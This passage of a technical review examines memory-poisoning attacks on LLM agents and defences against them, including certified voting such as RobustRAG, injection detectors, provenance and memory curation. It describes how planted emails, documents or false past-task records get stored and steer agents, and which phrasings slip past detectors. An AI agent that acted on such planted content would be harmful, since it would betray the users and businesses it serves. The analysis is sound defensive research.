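In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) criticise these attacks for the access they require. The attacker needs either the memory store itself, as in AgentPoison, or direct use of the agent, as in MINJA. For a personal assistant, that would mean having the owner's login details. They also criticise an attack called Zombie Agents because it depends on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it. They add that some researchers tested only agents they had built themselves.

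The objection about access is more serious for some agents than for others. Strangers can't normally talk to someone's personal assistant, but any customer can talk to a customer-service agent, and any staff member can query the shared hospital system. MINJA's assumption is realistic in the last two cases.

Torres and colleagues tested an attack that needs no login, in which the attacker sends the assistant's owner an email or calendar invitation. They adapted five published memory systems to work as office assistants and ran each with four language models. Every assistant began with memories of a simulated five-day working week. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants stored the planted message about 98% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they later retrieved it in about 94% of tests. Some assistants retrieved it much less often with the other two models.

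On average, the planted message changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. This figure seems to count only tests in which the assistant had retrieved the message, so the overall success rate would be lower. The two newest models had the highest rates. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, but in one memory system this was partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request at all. ExpeL, the system that stores past episodes, was the least affected, at 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as examples rather than established facts.

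These tests also favoured the attacker because the researchers chose each later request to match the planted message, and five days of office events leave few other memories that could be retrieved instead. Sunil and colleagues' results suggest that the rates could fall after months of genuine messages on the same subject.

### Reading and writing habits

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that both run on GPT-OSS-120B but handle memory differently. HERMES stores information freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw stores less and reads its memory only when it initiates a search. The paper's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in which a file, web page, email or other outside source contains planted content. Each case tests, in a later session, whether the agent acts on that content.

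HERMES stored the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Of the content each agent stored, 65% later affected HERMES's behaviour and 17% affected OpenClaw's. The paper's "attack success rate" covers only the storing step. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

The type of attack closest to the planted refund used a false record of a successful past task. By the same calculation, it succeeded about 26% of the time against HERMES and 4% against OpenClaw. HERMES's saved memory is already in the prompt, so it can load such a record without a close match. Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make an agent's memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison. But they compared only two agents, which differ in more than their memory habits. A fairer test would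 change one habit at a time in the same agent.

| Study | Access assumed | What the attacker plants | What the agent reads | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Can add documents | One document per question | Top 5 | 84–98% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | Can add documents | One document per question | Top 5 | 74–90% |
| Lu and colleagues | Can add documents | One document per question | Top results from a reduced collection | 61–91% |
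| Sunil and colleagues | Can query the agent | Two to four messages | Top 3 to 10 | 0–62% |
| Torres and colleagues | Can send email or invitations | One message | Top results in each memory system | About 60%, apparently once retrieved |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | Controls outside content | Content in a file, page or email | Saved memory, every session | About 43% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Controls outside content | Content in a file, page or email | Memory it chooses to search | About 5% |

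### Checking what the agent stores

The agent can check a record before storing it, for example with a detector built for prompt injection, in which outside text contains commands aimed at the model. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the planted content and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. It caught 84% of the content with obvious warning signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of the content that read like an ordinary fact or a past task. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on their own messages, it caught 85% of those that gave orders and 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

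Even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can discard many good records. If 100 of 100,000 records are planted, a detector with PromptArmor's average rates would catch about 68 of them and discard about 999 legitimate records, or roughly 15 for each planted record caught. DataFilter, another detector, flagged 53% of harmless content while catching only 23% of planted content.

Torres and colleagues designed a check specifically for memory, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on its future usefulness u, its reliability r, its source o and its type t. A fixed rule then combines the scores:

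usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

risk = t × (1 − o)

The agent stores the candidate if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and a plain fact has a score of 0. The owner's own statements have a source score of 1, a client's email 0.5 and an untrusted email 0.2. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a risk of 0.8, and the agent rejects it. The same instruction from a client has a risk of 0.5 and passes the risk check. A false fact has a risk of 0 whoever sends it, so only a low usefulness score can keep it out.

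This rule would do little to protect a customer-service agent. If customers counted as clients, nothing they wrote could have a risk above 0.5. In the researchers' tests, the middle level still admitted at least 70% of planted messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. It admitted an average of 15% of planted messages with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also added a screen that checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both defences, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time with those three models and 20% with Llama. Performance on ordinary work generally fell only slightly. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and someone who did could write messages to get past it.

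### Where a record came from

*Provenance* is information about where a record came from and which earlier records it draws on. An agent can use it to give a manager's written policy more authority than a customer's claim. The shop can also use it during cleanup to trace any rules the agent inferred from a planted record. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything the agents had derived from those skills recovered more, but not all.

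This kind of deletion can also remove many good memories. In LinEra, another system in the survey, deleting a source removes every memory written with that source in view. Deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time. Shorter passages made it possible to trace each memory to its source more precisely.

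Knowing a record's source also isn't enough to tell whether its content is true. Nearly all the customer-service agent's useful conversations come from customers, and so would a planted one. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they penalised information from untrusted sources. Stronger penalties could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

### When trust scores fail

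Sunil and colleagues combined several signs of trustworthiness into one score between 0 and 1. Their system checked whether an answer was correct, whether the code it came from was safe and relevant, and whether the record contained typical signs of an attack. It stored only records with high scores and lowered the scores as the records aged. Part of the check used the dataset's correct answers, which an agent in real use wouldn't normally have.

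The researchers tested the system twice on a set of 101 attack queries. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the trust check. None scored above 0.4, and the system rejected them all, including harmless ones. This kept harmful records out of the memory, but it also left the memory empty, so the agent couldn't learn from its work.

In the second run, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidate records, and 54 of those 82 were planted. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, while every rejected record scored 0.4 or less. Sunil and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold more carefully, but no threshold could have separated the planted records from the 28 harmless ones in this run, because they all had the same score. Filtering the records again at retrieval wouldn't have removed any of them either.

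The score mainly reflected how confident the model was in a record. Sunil and colleagues therefore also suggest checking a record's claims against a database that users can't change. For example, if a customer reports a damaged parcel, the agent could look up the delivery date before giving a refund, even if the complaint closely matches a stored one.

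## Can a vote among records guarantee that one bad record does not decide?

Checks on stored records will miss some bad ones, but a designer can limit how much any one record can affect the decision. In the parcel example, a majority vote among the five cases goes 4 to 1 for passing the customer to a human, and no single bad record can reverse that result, whatever it contains. This guarantee comes from a theorem about nearest-neighbour voting, and agents often don't meet its conditions.

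### The vote-margin theorem

The *vote margin* is the number of votes for the leading answer minus the number for the runner-up. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that a majority vote among the k nearest records keeps its answer, ties aside, if the number of bad records is at most

⌈margin / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A bad record here is any record that someone has added, altered or deleted. The proof is short:

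1. Each bad record changes at most one of the k voters. An added record pushes out the one at rank k, and a deleted record lets in the one at rank k + 1.
2. Changing one voter can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 2.
3. After e bad records, the margin is therefore at least margin − 2e. The leader still wins if e is less than half the margin, and the formula gives the largest whole number below that half.

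| k | Votes | Margin | Bad records the answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 to 2 | 7 | 3 |

Ties matter when the margin is even. If four records vote 3 to 1, one bad record can make the vote 2 to 2, and the original answer stands only if the tie-breaking rule favours it. When the rule does, Jia and colleagues add 1 to the margin in the formula. The agent also needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally distant records, because a random choice could change which records vote even when the stored records stay the same.

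The theorem also covers a bad record that is already in the bank. Deleting it counts as one change, so with a margin of 3 the bank would give the same answer without it, whether or not the shop knows which record is bad.

The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the refund was correct and the four handovers were mistakes, the vote would give the wrong answer. The guarantee also holds only if the votes count equally. Under the softmax weighting described earlier, one very close record can outweigh the other four.

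### How k affects the guarantee

The largest possible margin is k, the number of records retrieved, so a unanimous vote among five records survives two bad ones, and a unanimous vote among three survives one. An agent that retrieves a single record gets no protection.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, calculated the smallest number of replaced records that can overturn a correct answer. If a tie counts as a success for the attacker, this number is ⌈margin/2⌉, one more than the theorem's limit. For instance, relabelling two of the records that voted for the leading answer turns a 4 to 1 vote into 2 to 3. The theorem's limit therefore cannot be raised without more information about the attacker.

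One experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 stored examples and 10,000 test images. The average number of replaced or added examples needed to overturn an answer rose almost in proportion to k, the number of nearest examples that vote, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With a large k, accuracy stayed at around 80% even when the attacker could replace 100 examples for each test image. Deleting examples was a much weaker attack, probably because the next-nearest image usually shows the same digit.

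Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off and used k = 5,000 by default. MNIST has about 6,000 examples of each digit, so even a very distant neighbour can have the right label. An agent with 100 past conversations can't raise k like this without including unrelated cases in the vote.

The guarantee also assumes that k stays fixed. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that many systems choose k by testing different values on the stored data. A bad record far from the query can then change an answer by changing which k works best. In the parcel example, a change from k = 5 to k = 1 would turn the handover into a refund. A designer who sets k by hand avoids this problem. Li, Wang and Wang's method accounts for changes in k, and it can also prove that an answer is vulnerable. On a set of photographs with up to 150 bad records, it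 settled every test case, while Jia and colleagues' method settled 10%.

### Answering from each passage separately

A language model that reads all its records together doesn't hold a vote, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, solve this by having the model read the records separately. Their method, RobustRAG, has three steps:

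1. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers and limits the influence of each one.

A bad passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group, however closely the model copies it.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked clean passage. If the other nine split 6 to 3, the planted passage can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4, so the answer is safe. If they split 5 to 4, it can force a tie.

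Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's methods counts keywords instead. It counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose an attacker adds one passage to nine clean ones, each passage produces an answer, and a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers. Any word in two or more clean answers is kept whatever the attacker does, while a word in none of them, such as "Fuji" when the question is about the highest mountain, is dropped because the planted passage can add only one count. The attacker can therefore decide only whether to keep words that appear in exactly one clean answer. To certify the result, the researchers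 run the model on every combination of these words and take the worst answer. They record no guarantee if there are more than about 15 such words, since 15 words already have 32,768 combinations.

In the other solution, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If "Everest" has a total of 6.0 from the clean passages and "K2" has 2.5, the planted passage can't put "K2" ahead. For longer texts, when the lead is small, RobustRAG uses the token the model would choose without any passages. The certificate must then cover both choices wherever the attacker could affect which one RobustRAG uses, so the number of possible texts can grow very quickly.

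### What RobustRAG guarantees and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each question set and 50 biography requests, using ten Google Search passages for each question or request. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The last column gives a lower bound on the score when an attacker plants any single passage, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

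| Task | Combining rule | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | Majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| News questions, short answer | Token by token | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Token by token | 57% | 53% | 36% |
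| Biographies (score out of 100) | Keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | Token by token, stricter setting | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The guarantee is strongest when the answers are easiest to count. It covers 69% of the news questions in multiple-choice form but only about a third in short-answer form.

RobustRAG was more accurate under actual attacks than its guarantee requires. On the short-answer news questions, two known attacks reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 1% and 9%. With keyword counting, accuracy was 64% under both. The difference between 64% and the guaranteed 34% could mean that stronger attacks exist, or that the guarantee underestimates worst-case accuracy.

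With Mistral 7B, another small model, the method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary retrieval. The increase was well below tenfold, even with ten passages, because each call processes only one passage. Putting several passages in each group generally improved ordinary accuracy but weakened the guarantee, because there were fewer groups to outvote a bad one. The guarantee fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

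The certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures how well the defence works on a test set. It can't show whether a particular live answer is safe. For a choice between fixed options, however, the shop could apply the vote-margin theorem to the live votes, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Later methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Using the search ranking as a guide, the method then looks for a large set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads those documents together. In the parcel example, the refund contradicts all four handovers, so the handovers form the largest consistent set.

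Using the search ranking makes sense if the search engine is hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on the ranking because attackers can influence it too. Their caution seems right for an agent's memory, where a planted record can rank first just by resembling the expected query.

Two methods use geometry instead of counting votes. *PRA-RAG* (2026) computes embeddings for different combinations of passages and finds the centre of a ball that covers most of them. It reports an attack success rate as low as 1% against PoisonedRAG. Its certificate limits a score for how much planted passages can shift the meaning of the retrieved material, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates the direction of the unpoisoned majority with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Extreme values have little effect on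 a median. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have an average of 22 but a median of 3.

These methods can handle answers that don't match word for word. But the embedding has to separate good records from bad ones, and a false refund conversation may have nearly the same embedding as a genuine one.

### Consensus checks on an agent's memory

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains, the system generates a line of reasoning from each retrieved memory and measures how much each line differs from the others. It filters out the memories that produced unusual reasoning and stores the failures as "lessons" in a separate memory, which the agent consults before later actions. This is meant to catch records that look harmless alone and to stop the agent from storing a bad result as a precedent.

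A-MemGuard provides no guarantee. The vote-margin theorem holds because a bad record can change only one vote and the rule for counting votes is fixed. In A-MemGuard, a language model judges which reasoning is unusual, and nothing limits how often the model is wrong. *SMSR* (2026), which offers a certified defence based on random subsets of an agent's memory, makes the same criticism.

But a guarantee doesn't necessarily mean better results. In *SMSR*'s comparison, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the certified method and 3.8% against a simplified consensus check. The simplified check compares the agent's answer with the one it would give without its memory, and uses the memory-free answer if they differ. The test questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model couldn't know without its memory, so the check always flagged the planted answers. It would probably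 flag many correct answers too.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits A-MemGuard with stopping over 95% of attacks, but describes it as checking records before storage instead of at retrieval. An outside test of the published code in *MAFIA* (2026) was less favourable. It ran the checker with GPT-5.4-mini on an agent that answers questions about health records and retrieves four at a time. Across nine pairs of patients, the checker flagged 72% to 81% of the planted records that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones.

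Suppose one of four retrieved records is planted and the checker flags 76% of planted records and 45% of harmless ones. On average, 0.24 planted and 1.65 harmless records remain. The share of planted records falls from 25% to about 13%, but the agent loses nearly half of its harmless records.

A consensus check also needs more than one record to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a set of tests for planted memories, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record. An agent like AgentDriver, which retrieves a single record, would get no protection from that version.

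### Copies and descendants

The theorem counts each bad record separately, even when several come from the same person or mistake. Jia and colleagues apply this to added duplicates, so four copies of one planted conversation use up four of the allowed bad records. The winning answer in a 9 to 2 vote could survive three copies, but four would turn the vote into 5 to 6. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes the same weakness in A-MemGuard, which works against a few planted records but fails once consistent forgeries become the consensus.

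Honest copies count as separate cases in the margin, as they do in the effective number of cases. If the four handovers were nearly identical, the theorem would still hold, but a margin of 3 would be much weaker evidence that handing over is right.

The agent could instead give each customer or account one vote, so that the guarantee would apply to bad accounts, but an attacker with several accounts would still get several votes. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that such coordinated attacks show up in the records' metadata rather than their text, and propose a detector that checks the metadata. They aim to limit false alarms, which is a different guarantee from limiting the effect of a bad record.

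Records that descend from one error are harder to count. The theorem treats the bank as a fixed list and doesn't account for one bad record producing others. In the earlier example, one manager's exception led to 21 bad conversations. If they all voted on a new complaint, the correct answer would be certain to win only if its margin without them was at least 43.

These conversations come from different customers, so removing duplicates wouldn't merge them. *MemLineage* (2026) warns that a summary derived from a bad entry can look just like a legitimate one unless the system records where it came from. Zep Agent Skills, a system in Lin and colleagues' survey, links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If one of those runs is deleted, the system withdraws the skill from search until the skill is repaired. An agent could use similar links to give all records derived from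 one conversation a single vote, but it would have to know which earlier records influenced each action.

### When only one record has the answer

Voting limits a good record's influence as much as a bad one's. Suppose the shop changed its policy yesterday and only one stored conversation reflects the change. Four older conversations will outvote it, and a consensus check may remove it as an anomaly. The agent can't tell from the votes alone whether the odd record is wrong or is the only current one.

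Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones because otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. If the agent retrieves one useful passage and one planted one, the vote is tied 1 to 1, however many irrelevant passages it also retrieves.

With its settings for short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least 0.2n answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. This threshold is capped at three. If n is five or less, the threshold is at most 1, so every keyword survives, including those from a planted passage. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions had fewer than three relevant documents in the top five, which suggests that this could happen often.

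Answering from each record separately also fails when the agent has to combine records. One record might contain the delivery date and another the 30-day limit, and neither alone is enough to decide on a refund. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer. They suggest breaking harder questions into parts and answering each part separately, but every part would then need enough good passages of its own.

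### When actions can't be counted

A choice between giving a refund and passing the customer to a human is easy to put to a vote, but many agents produce code, driving paths or long series of actions. Two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common, so five correct programs might receive one vote each. Averaging doesn't always work either. If one stored path passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the obstacle.

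An agent could hold a vote among its records for each action, as RobustRAG does for each token. But the records may describe different methods. One record might describe starting a refund from the customer's account page, and another from the order page. After the first click, the records for the losing method describe pages that the agent isn't looking at, so their next votes may be useless.

A guarantee for a whole task also requires a safe margin at every step that matters. If each of 15 steps had a 90% chance of a safe margin, independently of the others, only about 21% of runs would have one at every step. Voting is more practical for a few important decisions with fixed options. The customer-service agent could write its messages without a vote and use voting only for the decision to send money.

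## Which changes to memory and retrieval reduce dependence on one record?

Where voting isn't practical, a designer can change what the agent stores, deletes and retrieves, or how the model uses what it reads. Some of these changes make an action less dependent on any one record, while others improve the record but leave the agent just as dependent on it. If the shop corrected the outcome in the refund case, the agent would handle the damaged parcel properly, but it might still be copying a single case. Most studies measure only success, which both kinds of change can increase.

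### Storing only records that pass a check

Xiong and colleagues tried two filters on what their agents stored. The coarse filter used a language model's judgement. For EHRAgent, the health-record agent, this filter only checked whether the model had declared the task complete. The strict filter compared each result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

| Records added | EHRAgent accuracy | AgentDriver success | Driving records at the end |
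|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 180 |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 2,125 |
| Those that pass the coarse filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 1,161 |
| Those that pass the strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 1,178 |

The driving agent kept almost the same number of records under both filters, but its success rates differed by 14 points, so the quality of the stored paths mattered more than their number. Strict filtering gave the agent better paths to copy but did not make it less dependent on the single path it retrieved.

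The strict filter needs correct answers or human reviewers, which many agents don't have. The coarse filter takes far fewer resources and gave EHRAgent most of the improvement, but the driving agent performed worse with it than when storing nothing new. The network agent did about equally well with every rule (60.0% to 63.3%).

Strict filtering can also leave gaps in memory. EHRAgent started with 100 records, attempted 2,392 questions and finished with 1,012 records, so about 1,480 questions added no record. If its failures were concentrated in one kind of question, the agent might have only one successful example of that kind to follow. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

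### Deleting records that lead to bad results

The rule that Xiong and colleagues used to delete records with poor results, which they call history-based deletion, removes record i when

fᵢ > n and (1/fᵢ) Σ Φ(q_m, e_m) ≤ β

fᵢ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, and Φ scores the agent's output e_m on each task q_m that used it. For EHRAgent with the strict evaluator, n was 5 and β was 0.7. If the agent had retrieved the refund case for six customers and handled only two correctly, the average would be 0.33 and the rule would delete the case, but four customers would already have received the wrong outcome. A bad record that the agent retrieves only twice a year would stay in memory for years.

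The rule can also delete good records by chance. If the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when it has a certain record, there is still a 34% chance that it succeeds on four or fewer of six tasks, which would put the record below the threshold.

| Evaluator | Agent | Without deletion | With history-based deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Strict | AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% |
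| Strict | Network agent | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| Coarse | EHRAgent | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Coarse | AgentDriver | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Coarse | Network agent | 60.7% | 53.1% |

With the coarse evaluator, the network agent's bank was slightly larger with deletion (1,115 records) than without it (1,083). The evaluator must therefore have approved more new answers even though the agent got fewer right. When the same unreliable judge controls storage and deletion, its mistakes can do harm at both steps. The trust scores described earlier had a similar weakness, because they mostly reflected a model's confidence.

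A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. With strict filtering, it shrank the three banks by 60% to 83% and changed performance by at most 1.5 points. Xiong and colleagues also combined the two rules with a formula that multiplies them, which would delete only records that both rules select. But the combined rule left the smallest banks under strict filtering, so the experiments probably deleted records that either rule selected.

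Shrinking a memory bank can increase dependence on the records that remain. When the network agent's bank holds 860 records, the agent retrieves the average record for 0.35% of queries. After the combined rule cuts the bank to 82 records, that rises to 3.7%, and each record is likely to have fewer close substitutes.

### Retrieving more records

Retrieving more records gives the model alternatives to the closest match. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested this with Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, without training it. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, success rose from 39.3% with one record to 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, it rose from 26.6% with one record to 34.7% with two, then fell slightly to 33.6% with four. The compute needed to run the model grew roughly in proportion to the number of records.

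Adding records can also lower success. Wang and colleagues tested their own memory design, described below, with one, five and ten records, using Qwen3-Coder-Next. Success was 86.0%, 96.0% and 91.3% respectively on ALFWorld, and 46.0%, 54.0% and 48.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers suggest that an agent with only one record is more sensitive to that example. The scores are consistent with this, but a single record also contains less information, which could lower success by itself.

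The best number of records to retrieve depends on the system. *MemCollab* (2026) settled on three entries. In *LatentMem* (2026), the memory system G-Memory got worse with more than three past runs. The paper's own method, which compresses the runs before the model uses them, kept improving. Adding records to a prompt doesn't limit the weight of each one, as a majority vote would, so a language model can read ten records and still copy the first.

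An agent can also search again at every step, so that a bad first match doesn't stay in the prompt for the whole task. Repeated searching raised Ministral's success on ALFWorld from 39.3% to 41.0% when the agent read one record at a time. With four records, it lowered success on the harder tasks from 65.0% to 55.7%. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues think changing the examples disrupted the agent, because its earlier actions stayed in the prompt after the examples that had guided them were removed.

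### Removing copies and adding variety

A longer list adds little if it repeats the same case. In the film-review experiments described earlier, models always followed four exact copies of the test review but didn't always follow one. Merging copies should therefore reduce their influence, and it also makes room for other records. In *All-Mem* (2026), a system for long conversations, leaving out the merging step lowered a measure of answer quality (F1) from 52.2 to 49.0.

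Merging duplicate records makes the agent rely less on one past decision, but it can increase the leave-one-out measure. If the bank holds four copies of the refund case, deleting one may change nothing. After they are merged, the decision counts once instead of four times, but deleting the remaining record removes the only example of a refund. Merging can also discard real evidence. If four managers independently passed similar complaints to a human, combining those conversations would count four decisions as one.

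*Maximal marginal relevance* keeps every record in the bank but penalises repetition during retrieval. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced it in 1998. The agent chooses records one at a time, each time taking the record r with the highest value of

λ s(q, r) − (1 − λ) max s(r, r′)

Here s is similarity, q is the query, and the maximum covers the records r′ already chosen. A λ of 1 gives ordinary top-k retrieval, and lower values favour variety.

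Suppose the refund case scores 0.97 against the new complaint, a near-copy scores 0.96 and the best handover scores 0.84. The two refund cases have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and the handover has a similarity of 0.80 to the original refund case. The agent takes the original first, because it has nothing to compare it with. The scores for second place are:

| λ | Copy of the refund | Handover | Second record |
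|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.348 | Copy |
| 0.5 | −0.015 | 0.020 | Handover |

The result switches at a λ of about 0.61. Both values in the table come from published experiments, so a system can use this method and still retrieve near-copies. The method also always keeps the closest record, however bad it is, and it can exclude independent handovers because their wording is similar.

There is little evidence that variety itself improves results. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) proposes choosing a set of memories that together best match the query. With 20 memories, this raised accuracy on questions about long conversations from 79.6% to 85.1%. But the best model that scored each memory separately, with no penalty for repetition, reached 87.1%. In *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operate graphical interfaces did best with a mix of similar and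 more varied past runs.

Retrieving varied records may not make an agent's actions more varied. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that once the prompt contains any positive facts from earlier attempts, a model treats them as true and its new attempts become more alike, regardless of which facts are retrieved. The paper tested only two of the four policies it discusses, using all the facts and using none, so its claim about selective retrieval is a prediction.

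### Ranking records by past outcomes

An agent can use past results to rank records as well as to delete them. *MemRL* (2026) stores each record with a learned utility Q, an estimate of how well the agent will do if it reuses that record on a similar task. It first finds similar records and then uses Q to choose among them. *MemQ* (2026) works in a similar way. It drops records below a similarity threshold and ranks the rest by a weighted sum:

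score = w_s × similarity + w_q × Q

Suppose both weights are 0.5, the refund case has a Q of 0.3 and the four handovers each have a Q of 0.8. The refund case scores 0.635, while the handovers score between 0.80 and 0.82. The refund case falls from first place to last, so an agent that retrieves four records would no longer retrieve it.

The robot experiments described earlier support this approach, since demonstrations with high estimated utility clearly outperformed the most similar ones. But those estimates came from hundreds of trial runs. A working agent has to learn from its own successes and failures, and several records may have contributed to each. A new record has no results, so its starting value determines whether the agent ever tries it.

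Ranking by outcome selects better records but doesn't limit how much any one of them matters. It could even increase dependence if a few high-value records kept taking most of the retrieval slots. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) also compares whole banks and keeps those that perform well, so it can account for how records work together.

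A combination of these methods did poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests. They adapted AutoRefine, a system that stores rules inferred from past tasks. Their version used maximal marginal relevance, ignored weak matches and regularly deleted the rules with the worst results. It succeeded more often than a simpler system that also stored inferred rules in two of nine combinations of model and task set, and less often in six. The two systems also wrote their rules differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap in success.

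### Rewriting a record for the current task

Even a good record contains details that don't apply to the new task, such as another customer's name or order number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, had a model turn the retrieved run into a short note for the new task. The note listed the steps that still applied, the values the agent had to look up again, the conditions under which the record was relevant, and a final check. For the refund case, the note might include instructions to look up the new order's delivery date and to ignore the old case if the deadline had passed.

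The researchers tested the notes on 2,391 tasks involving websites, office software and everyday apps. The agent succeeded on 62.3% of tasks with the notes and about 51.6% with the full run. The notes also reduced token use during the task by 48.9%, counting the tokens used to write them. The researchers had created the tasks by changing details in the stored runs, so a useful record usually existed. Their search found one for 94.8% of tasks, which is probably a higher rate than an ordinary memory bank would allow.

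The agent still used only one record per task. The note made it less likely to copy old details, but a record that looked sound and described the wrong procedure could still produce a bad note. The format seems to matter less when the agent only has to recall facts. In *What Deserves Memory* (2025), accuracy on questions about conversations was 76.9% with episodes rewritten as narratives and 75.3% with raw episodes.

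### Using guidance once and discarding it

*Anti-Persistence*, a design that Wang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, writes new guidance for each task and never stores it. They designed it to limit error reproduction, the cycle described earlier in which an agent infers the same faulty rule again. The agent keeps its past runs and their outcomes. For a new task, it chooses one of four ways to use them:

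- **Direct:** the model reads up to five past runs.
- **Imitation:** it extracts action patterns from successful runs.
- **Strategic:** it writes an overall plan based on successful runs.
- **Corrective:** it writes warnings based on failed runs, with one success for contrast if available.

To choose, the agent usually looks up ten similar past tasks and calculates a score for each option:

U = r̂ + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

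r̂ is the average reward when the agent used that option, with more weight on similar and recent tasks. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. N is the number of tasks it looked up, and n is how many of them used the option. The second term encourages the agent to try options it has rarely used. With ten tasks, it adds 0.54 to an option used twice and 0.38 to one used four times.

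This choice can itself depend on one past result. If only two similar tasks used the corrective option, with equal weight, changing one from failure to success raises the average by almost 0.5, which could easily decide the choice.

Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved raw runs, 49.0% for one that retrieved stored rules and 49.3% for one that retrieved both. It had the best result in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. Both exceptions were with Gemma-4-31B. On ALFWorld, an older method called Reflexion scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. On ScienceWorld, the agent that retrieved both runs and rules scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%.

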